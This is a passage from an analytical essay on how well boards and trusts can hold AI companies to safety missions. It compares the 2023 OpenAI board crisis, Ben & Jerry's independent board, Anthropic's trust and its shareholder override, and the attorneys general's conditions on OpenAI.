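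| 20 November | Does not yet give in | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigns; Murati and Sutskever both sign |
| 22 November | Agrees to reinstate Altman as chief executive; every director except D'Angelo will leave | A week later, Microsoft gets the right to send an observer to board meetings |

Safety was apparently part of the reason the directors dismissed Altman. They thought he was selling products too fast and telling them too little, and they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Personal conflicts may also have contributed.

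The directors seem to have owned little or no equity in the company, and its rules barred independent directors from having any financial interest. When a senior manager told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". A director with $50 million in shares would probably not have given that answer. To that extent, personal financial independence worked, because it left the directors free to vote for a decision that could lose other people an enormous amount of money.

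OpenAI's directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion on paper, its staff held part of that, and Microsoft could offer them all jobs. Money may not explain every signature on the staff letter demanding his return, since many employees liked him and the board had told them very little about why it fired him. Whatever their reasons, a company whose value lies mostly in its staff can't carry out a decision that nine in ten of them reject. The directors also lacked the habit of obedience that judges rely on. Thousands of officials carry out court orders they dislike because they expect everyone else to do the same.

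One crisis doesn't prove that overseers will always lose. Dismissing a popular chief executive is about the most drastic thing a board can do, and OpenAI's board did it without a successor who would stay on its side. The director who wants to delay the pathogen model for three months asks far less of the staff. Few engineers would quit over that, and some would probably agree with her. She would also have a better chance if she could show them the test results, since OpenAI's directors had nothing equivalent to show.

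### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. Unilever appointed two of the 11 directors. The other nine chose their own successors, and nobody could remove any of them unless a majority of the nine asked for it. The board could block uses of the brand that it thought would damage the brand. Unilever controlled money and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

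The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in both Israel and the territories, which left the directors with no way to stop the sales they had wanted to end.

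The board sued Unilever in 2022, settled, and sued again in 2024. During those years it faced nearly every kind of pressure an AI company could put on its overseers.

| Pressure on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pay | The board alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay the independent directors |
| Legal risk | It alleged in 2024 that Unilever had threatened to sue them individually |
| Money for the mission | In June 2025 Unilever stopped giving about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that its trustees had resisted basic oversight |
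| Tenure | In December 2025 the new parent company set a nine-year limit that also counted past service, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others |
| Appointment | The parent reportedly blocked a director whom the board had chosen |

Unilever denied the claims in the 2024 lawsuit. By the time of the term limit, it had spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. That left only the two company appointees. Magnum reportedly planned to pick a new independent chair, who would then choose the other directors. In January 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes, and their lawsuit was still pending in May.

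The contract gave the board substantial protection for 25 years. The owner, though worth far more than the brand, could not simply dismiss the board's nine members. But the parent got around the contract by changing the rules on who could serve, much as Hungary's government had used a retirement age against its judges. Unilever also didn't have to persuade the board about the brand, because it controlled the assets and could transfer them to someone else. An AI company could bypass a safety committee in the same way, by licensing a blocked model to a partner that the committee doesn't oversee.

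### Can overseers do too much?

Critics of boards like these usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and employees want their shares to rise. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, argue that they may also do too much. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes that the paper discusses.)

Fried and Reiter define "self-appointed mission guardians" as people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Nobody can measure how well guardians serve humanity, so their pay cannot depend on it, and outsiders cannot replace them if they do it badly. They may therefore hurt both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and find it at both firms where investors could not dismiss the guardians. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors ended up with permanent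 sales in Israel. At OpenAI, Altman remained in charge, while the directors and several of the most safety-minded researchers were gone.

Other foundations control companies without such crises. The Hershey Trust needs profits from chocolate to pay for a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on the drug company's dividends to fund its medical research grants. Both foundations therefore want their companies to be profitable, as investors do. OpenAI's mission can require the company to give up a profitable product, so the record of these foundations offers its investors little reassurance.

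The evidence for harm to Unilever's investors is weaker than it first looks. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value shortly after the announcement, but the company released disappointing results at about the same time. Its chief executive later resigned, but had also just failed in a very large takeover bid.

A bigger problem with the claim about harm to the mission is that the mission suffered at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI because others could defeat the overseers. Unilever had the assets, and OpenAI's staff could take jobs elsewhere. Both cases therefore fit the opposite conclusion, that these overseers had too little power to finish what they started. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article that predates the paper, takes roughly that view of Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the danger is a parent company that nobody checks, and that the law should give parents duties towards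 subsidiaries with a social purpose.

Fried and Reiter are more convincing when they worry that a mission can drift. Ben & Jerry's founding documents called its mission "nonpartisan" and focused on issues like farming and sustainability. Few people in 2000 would have expected its board to fight its owner over Israel two decades later. An AI trust could drift too if its members came to read a broad purpose like "the benefit of humanity" as covering every political cause they held. A narrower mandate, such as preventing models from helping to kill large numbers of people, would give them less room to do this.

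They also doubt that overseers at one or two firms would help the public much, because other firms would go ahead with whatever those overseers rejected. In the launch example, a competitor is only weeks behind. A delay still keeps one dangerous model off the market for a while, but the company's commitment doesn't restrict its competitors.

Fried and Reiter predict that few firms will copy the arrangement without a way for investors to end it. So far they seem right. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI to start AI companies, and neither adopted such a board, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

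### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust?

The weekend OpenAI seemed to be collapsing, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. One reason, he told TIME, was that even the directors chosen by the trust have legal duties to shareholders. The rules for changing the trust also protect investors.

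Under the 2023 design, the company could change the trust's powers in three ways:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could make a change alone, without the trustees' consent.

The same procedure covers the trust agreement, the company's charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company, so a successful vote could change all of them. The lawyers called the shareholders' power a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, call it a "kill switch". Anthropic had still not published the exact percentage required at that time. The trust agreement became public only with the company's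 October filing.

Fried told Gioino that this override makes the design workable, because trustees who fear dismissal will use their influence but won't go too far. This resembles Stephenson's prediction that courts survive by staying moderate. Fried and Reiter add that investors would probably not use the override if humanity were truly in danger, since the public and the government would object.

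That reassurance works best in obvious cases. In the launch example, the model raises the chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, and the experts disagree about the tests. Investors could sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable, and the public might never hear of the dispute. The override can also work without a vote if trustees give way because they expect to lose one, and outsiders will then think that the trust and the company agree.

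The share classes in the Anthropic filing change who could realistically use the override. Amazon and Google owned no voting shares in 2024, according to Israel, so they could not have voted on an override. The company's strategic partners still mostly hold shares without votes. If the founders' 50.1% of the general vote also counts in a vote on the trust, outside investors could not reach even half the votes without the founders. The founders would need about a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds majority and about half to reach three quarters.

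The filing also gives employees special shares that vote only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, Wall Street no longer has its own veto, and the people who can overrule the trustees include the executives the trustees are supposed to restrain.

Employees might protect the trust. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they would see the evidence before anyone outside. The founders could not act without them. But employees report to the executives and usually own shares, and about 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter against their board. The trust's survival in a serious dispute with Dario Amodei could depend on whether his employees sided against him.

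Defenders of the trust can point out that four directors out of seven can legally dismiss a chief executive, which is more power than most outside overseers will ever have. But critics are also right that the directors keep this power only as long as the people who can change the trust agreement tolerate how they use it. Before the listing, the trust's majority also could not decide every board matter on its own. Fried and Reiter found that the charter allowed some matters to require either the approval of a director elected by investors or at least 61% of the board, and four out of seven is 57%.

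### What the attorneys general can enforce at OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would become a large shareholder without control over the company. The investment firm SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a conventional company with no cap on profits. Five months later, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and does much of its work in California, and it needed both offices to accept the change.

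The attorneys general agreed not to object to the October 2025 reorganisation on condition that the Foundation control the company's board and the safety committee have the power to halt releases. According to Fried and Reiter, they also expect the Foundation to use its control for the mission, and they bar the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board and require most of the company's directors to be independent of management.

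If the Foundation appointed directors who ignored the mission, or its safety committee stopped doing its work, the attorneys general could apparently step in, but they could not realistically judge every launch. If the committee looked at the pathogen tests and honestly decided that the risk was acceptable, an attorney general would have trouble proving that it had neglected its duty, though the case would be easier if the committee had never met.

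The attorneys general may also lack the staff or the will to enforce the conditions. Their offices supervise thousands of charities and have few people who can read a model evaluation. Both are elected, so they may hesitate to slow down one of the country's most valuable companies, or may pick a fight with it because that is popular. The conditions can also change. Fried expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen them if the conditions make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

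Still, the episode is the best evidence so far that an outside enforcer can protect an AI company's overseers from its owners. The chief executive wanted the change and an important investor had tied funding to it, yet the nonprofit kept control because two officials with no shares in the company had to agree. They allowed other changes in the reorganisation, such as removing the cap on investors' profits.

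Anthropic's trust has no comparable enforcer. It isn't a charity, and its agreement gives the power to enforce it to the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders. The public also can't sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission. Israel told TIME that public benefit status gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". If the trustees and the executives both lost interest in safety, only shareholders would have the right to complain to a court, and they might not object.

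### Why a constitution is harder to change than a charter

| Overseer | Source of protection | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal judge | Constitution | Two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states | Courts |
| Federal Reserve governor | Statute | Congress, normally with the president's agreement | Courts |
| Central bank governor in the euro area | EU treaties | All the member states | EU Court of Justice |
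| Ben & Jerry's independent director | Contracts and the company's charter | Both sides together, though the owner has changed the bylaws alone | Courts, if the directors sue |
| Anthropic trustee | Trust agreement and the company's charter | Trustees with shareholders, or enough shareholders alone | The company and some shareholders, in court |
| OpenAI Foundation director | Nonprofit law, the company's charter and the conditions of October 2025 | OpenAI, if the attorneys general accept the change | Attorneys general |

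Courts appear in almost every row, so a company's overseers can use much of the same legal protection as a judge, at least if someone with the right to sue is willing to do it. The bigger difference is who can change the rules. Amending the US Constitution takes the agreement of people who want very different things, including politicians who expect to be in opposition soon, whereas shareholders mostly want the same thing. So 85% of shareholders may agree within a week that a profitable launch should go ahead, while 51% of a divided legislature may never agree on how to treat its courts.

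Constitutions can also be changed when one side controls enough votes. Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution twice in 13 months to change how judges are selected. A rule that only the beneficiaries of a launch can enforce has the weakness McCallum saw in contracts for central bankers, because it just moves the temptation to whoever enforces it.

A company can come closest to binding itself by giving a veto over rule changes to an outsider who gains nothing from its launches. OpenAI became subject to such a veto by accident, through charity law. Another company could write one into its charter, for example by requiring the consent of a university or a scientific academy before anyone can amend the trust. The outsider would only have to judge whether the company was changing the rules to win a particular dispute, which wouldn't require understanding the models.

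A permanent veto would also protect bad overseers. Trustees who drifted into politics, or blocked harmless models for years, could stay as long as the outsider refused to act. Investors would have good reason to avoid such a company, and a careful company that can't raise money will not influence how anyone builds AI.

A delay would solve much of this problem. A charter could let a large majority of shareholders end the trust, but only a year after publishing their reasons, and the trustees would keep their powers until then. Investors could still remove trustees who had lost all sense of proportion. Executives who wanted to launch the pathogen model this month would gain nothing from the vote, because the three-month fix would be finished long before the trust ended.
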